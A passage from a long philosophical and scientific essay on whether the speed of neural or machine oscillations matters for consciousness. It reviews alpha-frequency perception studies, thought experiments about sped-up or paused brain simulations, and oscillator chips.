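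Unconsciousness below 28 °C does not favour the frequency view either. At such temperatures the rhythms may have slowed, but neurons are also short of energy, signals between them are weaker, and the pattern of activity has changed.

### One flash or two

Alpha frequency offers a less drastic test because it varies among healthy, awake people, who may have alpha rhythms as different as 9 Hz and 12 Hz. If each alpha cycle gathers events into one perceptual moment, people with faster alpha should have shorter moments and be better at telling apart events that occur close together in time.

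The usual test is to show two brief flashes in the same place and ask whether there was one flash or two. Suppose that two flashes look like one whenever they fall within the same cycle. If the flashes are g milliseconds apart and can arrive at any point in a cycle of P milliseconds, they fall in different cycles with probability g/P. People should then see two flashes half the time when the gap is half a cycle, which is 63 milliseconds at 8 Hz and 38 at 13 Hz. Measured thresholds are typically 40 to 60 milliseconds, which agrees well with this prediction.

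By the same calculation, someone with 10 Hz alpha should see two flashes 12 milliseconds apart as separate about 12 per cent of the time. In a 1977 experiment, observers almost always saw them as one. So the alpha cycle can't be a simple frame with sharp edges, though it might still influence how long the brain combines its input.

A related test uses an illusion in which people often see two flashes when a single flash comes with two beeps about 100 milliseconds apart or less. In *Individual Differences in Alpha Frequency Drive Crossmodal Illusory Perception*, Cecere, Rees and Romei (2015) found that, among 22 participants, those with slower alpha still saw the false flash at longer gaps between the beeps, with a strong correlation of 0.70.

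Samaha and Romei, in *Alpha-Band Frequency and Temporal Windows in Perception*, combined 27 experiments on vision alone or on vision and hearing together. The average correlation between alpha frequency and fine timing was 0.46, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.39 to 0.53, so alpha frequency accounts for about a fifth of the variation between people. All 27 found a correlation in the predicted direction. A few small experiments reported suspiciously large effects, but Samaha and Romei calculated that it would take 252 unpublished experiments averaging no effect to make the result negligible.

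The main evidence against the link comes from Buergers and Noppeney (2022), in *The role of alpha oscillations in temporal binding within and across the senses*. They tested 20 people over several days with one or two flashes and zero, one or two beeps. Alpha frequency predicted neither how well people told one flash from two nor their bias towards one answer. Samaha and Romei reply that the sample was small and that many of the correlations had the predicted sign. Their reply is fair for differences between people, because an experiment with 20 participants would miss a true correlation of 0.46 nearly half the time. It is less convincing for changes within a person, because Buergers and Noppeney had many trials from each participant and still found no effect.

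Researchers on both sides are partly assessing their own work. Samaha and Romei each helped to run positive experiments in the meta-analysis, and Noppeney co-wrote a critical review, *Alpha Oscillations and Temporal Binding Windows in Perception* (Schoffelen, Pesci and Noppeney, 2024). Its criticisms are that the designs are ambiguous and that researchers analyse their data in too many different ways. The correlation is probably real, but smaller than the most striking experiments suggest. When Samaha and Romei pooled all 75 reported correlations, which gives more weight to the negative work, the average fell to 0.31.

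Faster alpha also doesn't mean that the brain does everything faster. *Individual alpha frequency appears unrelated to the latency of early visual responses* found that people with fast alpha apparently don't begin processing a picture sooner. *Beyond the Peak* found no link between the timing of touch and the peak frequencies of the cortex that handles touch. When two flashes come with one beep, people sometimes see only one flash, and the frequency of beta, rather than alpha, predicts this illusion. Different tasks seem to have different time windows, and a change in alpha affects some of them.

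### Pushing alpha up and down

These correlations could arise because a third factor sets both alpha frequency and the window, so experimenters have tried to shift alpha with transcranial alternating current stimulation (tACS), a weak oscillating current through the scalp. Cecere and colleagues found that a current slower than a person's own alpha lengthened the window for the flash illusion and a faster one shortened it. Samaha and Romei describe another experiment in which a moving coloured shape appeared to jitter at a rate close to the observer's alpha frequency, and tACS could speed up or slow down this apparent jitter.

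The most detailed recent work uses touch. In *Parietal alpha frequency shapes own-body perception by modulating the temporal integration*, D'Angelo, Lanfranco and colleagues (2026) used the rubber hand illusion, in which a robot taps a visible rubber hand while another taps the participant's hidden hand. Most people feel that the rubber hand is theirs if the taps coincide, but the illusion fails if one set lags too far behind. The experimenters measured how much delay people tolerated before the illusion failed, and how much they could fail to notice when judging whether the taps were simultaneous.

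Thirty people did both tasks on three days, with 8 Hz stimulation, 13 Hz stimulation or a sham current. Compared with the sham, 8 Hz stimulation widened both windows and 13 Hz stimulation narrowed them. The table converts the windows into cycles of the stimulation frequency.

| Task | Window at 8 Hz | Cycles | Window at 13 Hz | Cycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling that the hand is one's own | 208 ms | 1.67 | 138 ms | 1.79 |
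| Judging that taps are simultaneous | 156 ms | 1.25 | 101 ms | 1.32 |

The windows shrank by about a third in milliseconds but changed by less than a tenth when measured in cycles, as expected if a window lasts a set number of cycles rather than a set time. The cycle calculation assumes that the current shifted each person's alpha fully to 8 or 13 Hz, which it may not have done. D'Angelo and colleagues also compared the two alpha frequencies only with a sham, so a current at another frequency, such as 20 Hz, might have affected the windows too. Still, a general side effect of stimulation would be unlikely to widen the window at one frequency and narrow it at the other.

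Rhythmic lights and sounds have given less consistent results. In *Alpha-band sensory entrainment alters the duration of temporal windows in visual perception*, Ronconi, Busch and Melcher (2018) presented rhythms 2 Hz above or below each person's alpha frequency. Accuracy rose and fell faster after the faster rhythm. But in an earlier experiment, reported in *The Role of Oscillatory Phase in Determining the Temporal Organization of Perception*, people were slightly worse at separating flashes after an 11.5 Hz rhythm than after an 8.5 Hz one, the opposite of the prediction.

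### When things are experienced and whether they are

Everyone in these experiments stayed fully conscious. A volunteer whose window widened from 165 to 208 milliseconds still saw the rubber hand and felt the taps, but the wider window changed which taps seemed to belong together. Alpha frequency can therefore influence the timing of experience without determining whether a person is conscious, so this work is not evidence that consciousness needs a 10 Hz rhythm.

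Evidence from theta stimulation supports the same distinction. Lowet and colleagues describe an experiment in which magnetic stimulation slowed theta over the parietal cortex, and people could then hold more items in working memory. One explanation is that each item takes up part of a theta cycle, so a longer cycle has room for more. The stimulation changed how much people could keep in mind, but they were conscious throughout.

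Hepatic encephalopathy, in which liver failure impairs the brain, can change both perceptual timing and the level of consciousness. It slows the alpha rhythm, and Samaha and Romei cite three studies of patients and healthy people in which slower alpha went with a lower flicker-fusion frequency, the rate at which a flickering light starts to look steady. In severe cases patients become confused and then comatose, and their EEG slows further. But the toxins that slow the rhythms also disturb much else in the brain, so the coma can't be attributed to frequency.

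The alpha experiments are most relevant to the window view. If the windows keep a constant length in cycles, requiring a fixed number of milliseconds looks arbitrary even for humans. The results are less of a problem for the frequency view, since its defenders care mainly about gamma, and 8 and 13 Hz both count as alpha. The experiments also don't properly test the relational view, because speeding up alpha alone changes its ratio to every other rhythm.

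### From a factor of two to a factor of millions

Doublings are a convenient way to compare these changes of speed with the gap between brains and chips.

| Change | Factor | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling a person from 37 to 32 °C (projected) | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| Ripples, human to mouse | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| Alpha stimulation, 8 to 13 Hz | 1.6 | 0.7 |
| Hippocampal theta, human to rodent (midpoints) | 3.2 | 1.7 |
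| Crab stomach rhythm, 7 to 23 °C | 4 | 2 |
| 40 Hz to a 2 kHz oscillator chip | 50 | 5.6 |
| 40 Hz to a 1 GHz oscillator chip | 25 million | 24.6 |

The experiments on conscious people cover less than one doubling, and a gigahertz chip is almost 25 doublings away. A trend across such a small range says very little about the far end. Take the simultaneity windows, 156 milliseconds at 8 Hz and 101 at 13 Hz. They fit a window of about 1.3 cycles. They fit equally well if the window is 1.14 cycles plus a constant 14 milliseconds:

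W = 14 ms + 1.14/f

Within the alpha range, the two rules give windows that differ by a few milliseconds, which is hard to detect in a study of 30 people. At 1 GHz, the first rule gives a window of 1.3 nanoseconds and the second gives one of 14 milliseconds, about ten million times longer. No experiment on human alpha is likely to be precise enough to exclude the second rule.

Whether the constant 14 milliseconds would apply to a chip depends on where it comes from. It would not apply if it reflects how quickly nerve endings in the skin and eye recover, but it would if it reflects some law about experience itself. The crab's rhythm collapses when the animal gets too warm, and a human EEG goes flat when the brain gets too cold, but both failures depend on proteins and energy supplies that a chip doesn't have. They show where neurons stop working, which may be far from any limit on minds.

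One alert person with a 26 Hz gamma rhythm would be enough to rule out a universal frequency requirement, without any such extrapolation. The relational view is much harder to confirm, because even if a brain stayed conscious at half speed, more than 20 doublings would remain untested.

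## Thought experiments about speeding up, slowing down and pausing a mind

*Welfare and felt duration* (Mogensen, 2023) describes a thought experiment about a woman named Simone, whose nervous system contains tiny probes from birth that record everything her neurons do, down to the molecular level. After her death, engineers use the records to build a digital simulation of her brain activity. They run it several times, changing only the hardware's clock speed, so some runs take less than an hour and others take decades. If the simulation ran 25 million times faster than Simone's brain, an eighty-year life would take about 101 seconds.

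The main argument that speed doesn't affect experience is that every run of a simulation passes through the same states, with each state causing the next in the same way. Every run therefore produces the same reports, so if the simulated Simone says on the slow run that the sea looks blue, she says so on the fast run too. If experience depends only on which states cause which, she has the same experience on both runs.

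Shiller's (2023) account of functionalism in *Implementational Considerations for Digital Consciousness* makes this last step precise. He treats a functional organisation as a set of claims such as "if part A is in state X, part B is in state Y and input C arrives, then part A moves to state U". A system has the organisation if its parts make all the claims true. These claims don't specify how long a move takes, so a system that satisfies them at one speed satisfies them at any speed. A critic could add durations to the claims, and Campero and colleagues have pointed out that the definition of a computation can include timing. So functionalists can treat speed as irrelevant, but functionalism doesn't require them to.

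The matching reports are weak evidence because they follow from the way the case is set up. The fast Simone would make them even if she experienced nothing. Shiller makes the same point about functional duplicates in general. He also imagines a theory on which a system is conscious if it either has a global workspace or is a toaster. This theory gives the right answer for every human being, but it is a bad theory because including toasters is arbitrary. A theory that required a global workspace running below 1,000 Hz would also be arbitrary unless something explained the limit.

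### Playing back a recording

The engineers could also skip the simulation and play back Simone's records, setting each memory cell to its recorded value at the right moment. *Some thought experiments on digital consciousness* raises the question of whether playing back a computation differs meaningfully from performing it.

There is at least one difference. If someone alters a value halfway through a simulation, later values change in response. In a playback they stay the same, because they come from the record. Anyone who thinks that the sequence of states is enough for consciousness has to accept that the playback is conscious, and probably a very detailed flip book as well. The argument for indifference to speed avoids this result by requiring each state to cause the next. (The chip that received a recording of the simulated garden is a different case, since only its input was recorded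 and its own states still caused one another.)

### Speeding up in small steps

In 1995, the philosopher David Chalmers published an argument that silicon could support the same experiences as neurons. He imagined replacing someone's neurons one at a time with chips that respond exactly as the neurons did, so that the person's behaviour never changes. If the finished silicon brain had no experience, either experience vanished suddenly when a chip replaced a single neuron, or it faded along the way. A sudden loss seems arbitrary. If experience faded, at some point the person would see only a faint pink while sincerely judging that they saw bright red, despite being attentive and rational. Chalmers found both possibilities implausible and concluded that the experience would survive.

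Chalmers's argument about replacing neurons with chips concerns the brain's material, not its speed. His chips have to keep pace with the remaining neurons, so the brain's timing stays the same throughout. Speeding up one part at a time would put it out of step with its neighbours and destroy the phase relations that synchrony theories rely on. Adapting the argument to speed therefore takes two stages. The first replaces every neuron with a chip that could respond much faster but is set to respond when the neuron would have. The second speeds up the whole system by 1 per cent repeatedly, reaching a factor of 25 million after about 1,712 steps.

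This version needs four premises:

- Each step preserves every state and every causal link, which means that noise and delays must change along with everything else.
- The surroundings speed up too. Otherwise the person would notice the world slowing down, and their judgements would change.
- Experience does not vanish because of a 1 per cent change in speed.
- A rational person cannot be badly wrong about whether they are having vivid experiences.

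The third premise is plausible but not certain, because small changes sometimes have large effects, as they do near the critical coupling in the Kuramoto model. But rescaling time never moves a network across that threshold, so a sudden loss of experience would need some other cause.

Frequency theorists are more likely to reject the fourth premise, about judgements. They can say that experience fades as the rhythms leave the required range, while the system keeps making the same judgements. The same reply applies to Chalmers's original argument about silicon. Someone who accepts that argument has little reason to resist its extension to speed, but the extension gives no new reason to accept the fourth premise.

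### A thousand-year pause

Suppose an operator stops Simone's simulation in the middle of a word, stores its state and restarts it 1,000 years later. She finishes the word without noticing the pause. Did she experience anything during it?

In *Consciousness in transitions*, the philosopher Alexander Pruss (2017) argues that if a computer is conscious because it computes, it is conscious only while its state is changing. A digital processor does a burst of work at each tick of its clock, then holds its state until the next tick. While it holds a state, someone could cool it to near absolute zero without disturbing that state. A frozen computer presumably experiences nothing, and a computer holding a state is functionally very similar to a frozen one. Pruss thinks the clock is external to the mind, since a person tapping a telegraph key could supply the ticks.

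On this account, a pause of 1,000 years contains no experience, and neither do the much shorter pauses within ordinary clock cycles. Suppose simulating one second of Simone's life takes a billion clock ticks, each followed by half a nanosecond of work. At 1 GHz, the processor is idle for half of that second. If the clock ticked once in a millennium, the same billion ticks would take a trillion years, about 70 times the age of the universe, but the processor would still be active for half a second in total. Anyone who accepts the gigahertz version but rejects the millennium version needs to explain why the length of the gaps matters.

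A window fixed in seconds would supply an explanation. If one moment of experience can cover at most a few hundred milliseconds, the two halves of Simone's word belong to different moments, even though she later reports hearing it whole. (If a window is a count of changes, as Bennett proposes, a pause in which nothing changes does not lengthen it.)

Pruss's comparison with freezing is open to question because a processor that is holding a state is ready to respond to the next tick, and a frozen one may not be. This matters if consciousness depends on a system's dispositions, as it does on Shiller's description of functionalism. Mogensen, discussing human perception, suggests that experience could continue between changes in its content, as a liquid crystal display holds one picture until the next arrives. If computers worked like this, pausing Simone for a thousand years during a toothache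 would have the strange but not contradictory result that her toothache lasted a thousand years and she remembered only an instant of it.

Shiller describes an even slower kind of computation. Each year, a publisher produces a many-volume atlas recording the state of every neuron in one human brain. The editors prepare each edition by working out from the previous one what every neuron would do next. If each edition moved the brain forward by a millisecond, one second of its life would take 1,000 years. Shiller thinks the atlas is probably not conscious, and most readers will agree.

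Slowness may have little to do with this reaction. Shiller also imagines a machine that dismantles a frozen brain and builds a new frozen brain out of different atoms, in the state the first would have reached a moment later. It then does the same to the new brain. Shiller's intuition is that this series of brains would not be conscious, even if the machine produced brain states at the normal human rate. He suggests that the atlas and the frozen brains lack the power to bring about their own next states and lack parts that persist from one state to the next, but a fast chip could have both.

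Dung and Kersten (2024), in *Implementing artificial consciousness*, doubt that such intuitions are reliable. People disagree about these cases, and many become more willing to attribute consciousness when they remember that the system would talk about its experiences just as a human does. Dung and Kersten also argue that if the right computation is enough for consciousness, there is no good reason to impose special conditions on how a system carries it out. Their argument applies to speed requirements too, since a slow calculator still does arithmetic. Someone who wants a speed requirement would do better to say that consciousness requires more than computation. Dung and Kersten mention system-wide synchronization as one of the biological functions it might require.

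### The luminous room

Paul and Patricia Churchland gave a well-known reason to distrust intuitions about slow systems in a 1990 article answering John Searle's argument about a man who follows rules for answering questions in Chinese. They imagined a critic of James Clerk Maxwell's theory that light consists of electromagnetic waves. The critic waves a magnet in a dark room. According to Maxwell, this produces electromagnetic waves, yet the room stays pitch dark, so the critic concludes that electromagnetic waves cannot be enough for light.

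The critic is wrong because the waves are there but are far too slow and weak to see. A hand moving back and forth twice a second produces waves at 2 Hz, with a wavelength of 150,000 kilometres. Green light has a frequency of about 550 trillion Hz. The Churchlands thought that a man shuffling symbols by hand might mislead us in the same way. His room seems to contain no understanding, but that is how things might seem even if the theory under attack were true. (Searle replied that electromagnetic waves have physical effects of their own, whereas formal symbols do not.)

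The analogy shows that a slow system's apparent lack of a mind is weak evidence against a theory that implies it has one. This applies to the atlas and the millennium clock, but the analogy doesn't show that either is conscious. The Churchlands could explain the dark room because Maxwell's theory already had independent support, and no theory of consciousness has such support.

A frequency theorist can also use the analogy to support the opposite conclusion. Maxwell's equations for empty space hold at every frequency, but people can see only a narrow range. Consciousness could be like electromagnetic radiation in general and occur at any speed, or it could be like visible light and disappear outside a certain band. In the second case, many small changes in speed could take a system out of the band. Raising the frequency of green light by 1 per cent at a time would make it invisible within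 about 40 steps. The gradual speed-up argument avoids a similar result only because of its premise about judgements, which has no equivalent for light.

The visibility of light depends on its frequency because pigment molecules in the eye respond only to photons with a suitable amount of energy, and a photon's energy is proportional to its frequency. The frequency view needs a comparable explanation of why consciousness would depend on frequency. Visibility is also a relation between light and an observer, whereas experience is supposed to belong to the system that has it. The closer counterpart to visibility may be how easily people can recognise a mind, which probably depends on the mind's speed.

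### A life in one turn of a crank

Pruss takes the idea of speeding up a computation to its limit. He imagines a Newtonian world whose gears are perfectly rigid, mesh perfectly and have no friction, so that a push at one end of a mechanism instantly moves the other end. If a brain is deterministic, one set of gears could compute its second state from its first, another could compute the third from the second, and so on. An eighty-year life with a new state every millisecond would take about 2.5 trillion sets, and one turn of a crank would move them all at once.

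The third state still depends on the second but does not come after it. Pruss concludes that either computational theories of mind are false, or many years of felt experience can occur without any real succession in time. A commenter on his post made the conflict clearer with the example of a day that begins with a sensation of red and ends with one of green. It seems impossible to have exactly that stream of experience unless the green sensation really comes after the red one.

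Someone who thinks that computation is enough for consciousness could simply accept Pruss's result, but there are several ways to avoid it.

Pruss suggests that the gears might have an internal time, consisting of the order of causes and effects. The green sensation would then come after the red one in internal time, even though an outside clock shows no difference. He later raised a problem for this idea. Alice, a conscious computer, has an unpleasant time thinking about the foundations of mathematics on day 5 and thinks about group theory on day 6. An operator then restores a backup from day 4, so on day 7 she thinks about foundations again. No computation on day 6 leads to the thoughts of day 7, yet on day 6 it would be rational for her to dread them as her next experiences. If so, the order of her experiences differs from the causal order of her computations. A defender of internal time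 could reply that the restored Alice continues from day 4 and that day 6 was the end of a separate branch.

Another option is to deny that the gears compute. One commenter argued that a real computing device has to dissipate energy to settle into each new state, so a frictionless one could not compute. Pruss answered that the friction only needs to be low enough for the crank to move everything at once. He also suggested aiming the argument only at philosophers who think time objectively passes, since they would find it harder to appeal to a separate internal time.

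Functionalists have a better reply to Pruss if they use Shiller's formulation. His claims describe parts that move from one state to another, whereas each gear in Pruss's machine moves to just one new position in the whole life. Trillions of different gears would have to count as the same part at different moments for any part to pass through a series of states. A functionalist can reject this and require parts that persist and change, which excludes the crank machine but not fast chips whose parts persist.

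A relational theorist can also require that states occur in succession without requiring any particular speed. If a network is sped up by any finite factor, the interval between two of its states stays above zero and the earlier state still comes first. Only an infinite speed-up removes the order. Pruss's argument therefore challenges theories that ignore time altogether, but not theories that ignore only absolute speed.

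### What the Turing model leaves out

The mathematics of computation may seem to show more directly that the speed of a mind doesn't matter. Alan Turing's model of a computer defines a computation by the sequence of configurations the machine goes through. The model doesn't include how long the machine spends in each one. The argument is that if the mind is a Turing-style computation, elapsed time must be irrelevant to it.

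Mogensen objects that a model can leave out time even if time matters to the mind, just as a road map can leave out contour lines even if the country is hilly. Experience unfolds in time, so a model that omits time is presumably incomplete. He notes that defenders of the computational theory of mind already supplement their models with assumptions about how long the brain takes to perform each operation. His objection removes one argument for thinking that speed is irrelevant, but it does not show that physical duration matters.

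One reply replaces the Turing machine with two brains that undergo the same physical events, but one twice as fast as the other. In the faster brain, signals travel at twice the speed and the gaps between spikes are half as long. It seems that any plausible theory should imply that both brains have the same experiences and that those experiences are equally good or bad.

This is a better argument, because it uses complete brains instead of an abstract model. But the brains still differ physically in their rates. If the same charge crosses a membrane in half the time, for example, the current doubles. Someone who thinks that rates matter will not accept that matching everything else is enough, though the example does challenge them to explain which rate matters and why.

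Relativity provides a case with no such physical differences, but it doesn't settle the dispute. A brain travelling past the Earth at 87 per cent of the speed of light takes two seconds by Earth clocks to do what takes one second by a clock on board. Few people would expect the traveller's experience to change. A frequency theorist can agree, because the traveller's gamma rhythm still runs at 40 Hz by the onboard clock. Mogensen likewise measures the objective duration of a pain by an ideal clock that travels with the sufferer.

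### How long it feels and how much it matters

Simone's fast run raises three questions: whether she experiences anything, how long her experience feels, and how much it matters to her welfare. Mogensen is mainly concerned with the third. He assumes for the sake of argument that every run produces the same experiences, so his doubts about duration don't concern whether a fast mind could be conscious.

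On the second question, Mogensen separates felt duration from judged duration. Someone who is in pain for six minutes but believes it was five has misjudged the time, but this doesn't make the pain any better. He discusses two accounts of felt duration. On one, time feels slow when our thoughts run fast relative to events around us. On the other, experience comes in discrete frames, and felt duration depends on how many there are. Both suggest that an eighty-year life would feel equally long on every run, provided that the simulated surroundings keep pace, because the fast run has the same ratio of thoughts to events and the same number of frames.

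Many people infer that the runs are equally good or bad for Simone, because she could not tell them apart. Mogensen replies that we first have to decide which moments to compare. If we compare the runs one minute after each begins, she is a newborn in a run that takes decades and about 47 years old in the run that takes 101 seconds. If we compare them at matching points in her life, we have already assumed that subjective time is what counts.

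It would be too weak to require only that *some* way of pairing the moments makes the experiences indistinguishable. Mogensen imagines a mind with almost no memory that feels a constant pain, in one case for one second and in another for two. The rule

f(t) = 2t

pairs each moment t of the shorter pain with a moment of the longer one, and the mind could never tell the paired moments apart. Yet two seconds of this pain is surely worse than one.

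A relational theorist can accept this example. If the mind runs at the same speed in both cases, the longer pain involves twice as many physical events, so the rule does not pair its events one to one with those of the shorter pain. Simone's runs, however, do match event for event. The example therefore shows that indistinguishable moments are not enough, but it does not show that duration in seconds matters when the events are the same.

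The number of frames might still seem to make fast pains enormously important. If a fast mind packs 25 million times as many frames into a second, perhaps a second of its pain is 25 million times worse. Mogensen sees no reason why the number of frames should matter in itself. It could matter indirectly if consciousness flickers on and off, so that extra frames fill gaps that would otherwise contain no experience. If each frame lasts x milliseconds and each gap y, filling all the gaps multiplies the time in pain by at most

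1 + y/x

If frames last 20 milliseconds and the gaps between them last 80, the limit is 5. A limit of 25 million would require a person's experience to fill only about 2.3 milliseconds of a 16-hour day.

If Mogensen's doubts are right, a toothache that lasted 144 microseconds in a fast mind might matter very little, even if it felt like an hour to that mind.

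## What each view says about oscillator chips and simulated oscillators

No machine can yet simulate a brain like Simone's, but engineers already build networks of physical oscillators that run millions of times faster than gamma rhythms. These networks are far simpler than brains, but checking a real chip against each view still shows which conditions the chip meets and where the view is too vague to tell.

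### Three kinds of oscillator hardware

A ring oscillator is a loop of transistor circuits whose signal keeps flipping between high and low. Engineers use arrays of them for problems such as splitting a network into two groups with as many links as possible between them. Each oscillator represents one member of the network, and its phase, 0 or 180 degrees, shows which group that member is in. *DROID* (Kumar, Ramprasath and colleagues, 2025) describes positive couplings, which pull oscillators into phase as in the Kuramoto model, and negative ones, which push them into opposite phases. The array settles into an arrangement that satisfies many of its couplings, though not always the best arrangement.

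One such chip has 1,440 ring oscillators running at 100 MHz. In each run they interact for 20 cycles, which takes 200 nanoseconds but would take half a second at 40 Hz. The chip then takes 182 nanoseconds to push every phase towards 0 or 180 degrees and 568 nanoseconds to measure the result.

Spin-torque oscillators are tiny magnetic devices. Romera, Talatchian and colleagues (2020), in *Binding events through the mutual synchronization of spintronic nano-neurons*, connected three of them in a network inspired by the idea that brains bind events through synchrony. In their task, each of four cheeses makes three neurons in an imaginary mouse fire at characteristic times. Each spike starts a gradual change in one oscillator's frequency. If the spikes have the right timing, the three frequencies converge and the oscillators lock. The network was correct 94 per cent of the time, although always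 answering "no" would have scored 75 per cent, since only a quarter of the samples were the target cheese.

Vanadium dioxide oscillators use a material that switches between insulating and conducting. *Monolithically Integrated VO2 Mott Oscillators for Energy-Efficient Spiking Neurons* (2026) describes two of these oscillators, which interact through a transistor on the same chip, as a proof of concept for larger networks. The table gives frequencies typical of earlier vanadium dioxide networks, and its locking time assumes that a pair needs ten cycles to lock.

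| Hardware | Frequency | Oscillators | Coupling | Time to lock | Task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring-oscillator array | 100 MHz | 1,440 | Circuits between oscillators | Up to 200 ns allowed | Optimization problems |
| Spin-torque network | 150–450 MHz | 3 | Microwave currents they emit | Tens of ns | Recognizing spike sequences |
| Vanadium dioxide pair | 2 kHz–3 MHz | 2 | Transistor | 5 ms–3.3 µs | Demonstration only |

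Magnetic networks can also be much larger. *Ultra-large mutually synchronized networks of 10 nm spin Hall nano-oscillators* (Behera, Chaurasiya and colleagues, 2025) reports that each fully synchronized array, including the one with 105,000 oscillators, produced a single sharp signal. Such a signal is useful for wireless communication, but a relational theorist looking for a rich pattern would find only one rhythm.

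### The ring-oscillator array under each view

The 1,440-oscillator array runs 2.5 million times too fast to meet a 40 Hz requirement that applies to every system. If the requirement applies only to brains, the frequency view sets no requirement for the array. The array does satisfy Hunt and Schooler's velocity/frequency rule, because signals cross the chip in at most a few nanoseconds, which is less than the 10-nanosecond cycle.

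A window fixed at 100 milliseconds would cover more than 100,000 runs of the array. Nothing in the oscillators combines one run with the next, so the array fails this version of the window view. It passes if the window only has to last several cycles, because the oscillators influence one another for 20 cycles before the chip fixes their phases. We can't judge the array by IIT's temporal grain rule until someone calculates its φ.

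A chip with fast oscillators can still combine events over a long window. In one trial by Romera and colleagues, the spikes came at 0, 294 and 400 seconds, and the oscillators locked after about 760 seconds. The oscillators ran at hundreds of megahertz throughout, while slow changes in current combined the events. Romera and colleagues think the same kind of network could recognize a sequence in tens of nanoseconds.

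The real-time view is harder to apply because the array has no body. Its surroundings are the equipment that supplies it with problems to solve, and that equipment can be too slow to keep up with it. *An FPGA-ASIC Co-Design Framework for Capacity-Constrained Physics-based Ising Chips* (Yin, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a ring-oscillator chip that solves a 45-variable problem in about 77.5 microseconds. Larger problems have to be divided into pieces. With a 300-variable problem, an ordinary processor took 2.15 milliseconds to prepare each piece, so the chip was idle more than 96 per cent of the time. A purpose-built controller prepared the pieces fast enough to keep the chip busy.

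The exchange runs in both directions, since the chip's answers affect the pieces it receives next. But a queue of mathematical problems is very different from a garden with a ball in it. The real-time view does not specify what counts as surroundings, so we can't tell what it implies about the array.

The array clearly meets the basic relational condition, because its oscillators develop steady phase relations through mutual influence. It is less clear whether the pattern is rich enough. Every phase ends up near 0 or 180 degrees, which divides the oscillators into two groups. About 10⁴³³ divisions are possible, but the array settles on one per run, and a controller has to restart it to get another.

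Much of the variety also has little to do with the problem. When the array solved one problem 500 times, any two answers differed in at least 6.4 per cent of the oscillators. Random starting phases and noise can both cause this, and *A Probabilistic Behavioral RTL Simulation Framework for Probabilistic Compute Fabrics* (2026) notes that small changes in timing can change a ring-oscillator chip's solution. A theory that counted patterns regardless of what they represent would therefore include variety caused by noise.

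| View | Condition | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency, in every system | Oscillation near 40 Hz | Fails | It runs at 100 MHz |
| Frequency, in brains only | None for chips | Undefined | The claim does not cover chips |
| Frequency, velocity/frequency rule | Signals cross the system within a cycle | Meets | Crossing takes a few ns of a 10 ns cycle |
| Window, fixed length | Integration over 100 ms | Fails | A run takes 950 ns |
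| Window, in cycles | Integration over several cycles | Meets | Oscillators interact for 20 cycles |
| Window, IIT | A grain at which φ is greatest | Undefined | Nobody has calculated φ |
| Real-time | Pace suits body and surroundings | Undefined | No body, and unclear surroundings |
| Relational, basic | Steady phase relations | Meets | The oscillators lock |
| Relational, rich patterns | Enough varied and changing patterns | Undefined | No agreed threshold |

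Meeting any of these timing conditions only removes one reason for ruling out consciousness in the array and is not evidence that the array is conscious. Every synchrony theory requires more than timing. For example, Crick and Koch's requires a link to working memory, and Llinás's requires a link to sensory content. An array with random couplings that solved no problem could meet the same timing conditions.

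The failures are not decisive either. Shiller, Duffy and colleagues (2026), in *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model*, assess AI systems and animals using 206 indicators and 13 perspectives on consciousness. They think it is too early to treat any observable indicator as necessary or sufficient, and they are unsure how strictly to apply requirements that theorists developed for humans. A 100-millisecond window is one such requirement.

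### A 40 Hz difference between gigahertz oscillators

Suppose one oscillator runs at 1 GHz and another runs 40 Hz faster. Their phase difference goes through a full cycle 40 times a second, yet neither of them oscillates at 40 Hz. A frequency analysis of the two signals would show a peak at 1 GHz, another 40 Hz above it, and nothing at 40 Hz. Adding the signals does not change this:

cos(2πf₁t) + cos(2πf₂t) = 2 cos(π(f₂ − f₁)t) cos(π(f₁ + f₂)t)

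The sum is a gigahertz wave whose strength rises and falls 40 times a second. To get a voltage that varies at 40 Hz, we need a circuit that responds to the wave's strength, as an AM radio does.

The two oscillators also have to be almost isolated from each other. Romera and colleagues' oscillators locked when their frequencies were within 5 MHz, a range 125,000 times wider than 40 Hz. In the Kuramoto model, a pair whose coupling is slightly too weak to lock drifts at

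f_drift = √(Δf² − f_c²)

where Δf is the detuning and f_c is the largest detuning at which the pair would lock, both in hertz. If f_c is 30 Hz, a detuning of 50 Hz produces a drift of 40 Hz. The drift is uneven, because the pair lingers near the phase difference at which it almost locks.

Noise is another obstacle. Behera and colleagues' sharpest signal, at 26.2 GHz, was spread over 25.3 kHz, about 630 times the difference we want to detect. Quartz-controlled oscillators are steady enough, so the example is physically possible.

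Whether the drift counts as 40 Hz oscillation depends on what the oscillation is supposed to do. A frequency theorist who follows Crick and Koch needs a rhythm that makes some signals more effective than others. The drift alone doesn't do this, but it could if a detector turned it into a 40 Hz signal that opened and closed a circuit. That signal would be as real as any other rhythm. A theorist who requires the individual oscillators to run at 40 Hz would still reject it.

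The drift takes 25 milliseconds to complete a cycle, but it doesn't create an integration window either, because it doesn't combine what happens in that time. IIT gives an uncoupled pair a φ of zero at every grain, since neither oscillator affects the other. On the real-time view, the drift matters only if it helps control a process that follows outside events.

A relational theorist should accept that the drift is a changing phase relation, but it is the opposite of phase locking. Two such pairs could drift in step with each other, which would be synchrony at a slower level. The theorist also has to specify what the pattern includes. A 40 Hz oscillator and an 80 Hz oscillator drift through the same phase differences at the same rate as the gigahertz pair. The two pairs are therefore alike if only phase differences matter, but very different if the preserved ratios matter too, because the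 slower gigahertz oscillator completes 25 million cycles in the time the phase difference takes to drift through a full cycle, while the 40 Hz oscillator completes one.

### A simulation that runs 100 times too slowly

Now suppose that an ordinary computer simulates a 40 Hz network and takes 100 seconds to simulate one second. If its processor runs at 3 GHz, there are three candidates for the simulation's frequency:

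- 40 Hz is the frequency in simulated time, the time variable in the program's equations.
- 0.4 Hz is how often the stored phases complete a cycle by a clock on the wall.
- 3 GHz is the frequency of the processor clock, which ticks 7.5 billion times during each simulated cycle.

The processor clock is the weakest candidate, because it would tick at the same rate if the computer were simulating the weather. The other two figures are both correct, but one uses simulated seconds and the other uses real seconds. Simulated seconds are numbers, and the program could label them minutes without changing anything the computer does. Anyone who thinks physical frequency matters should therefore choose 0.4 Hz, if they accept that stored numbers can oscillate at all.

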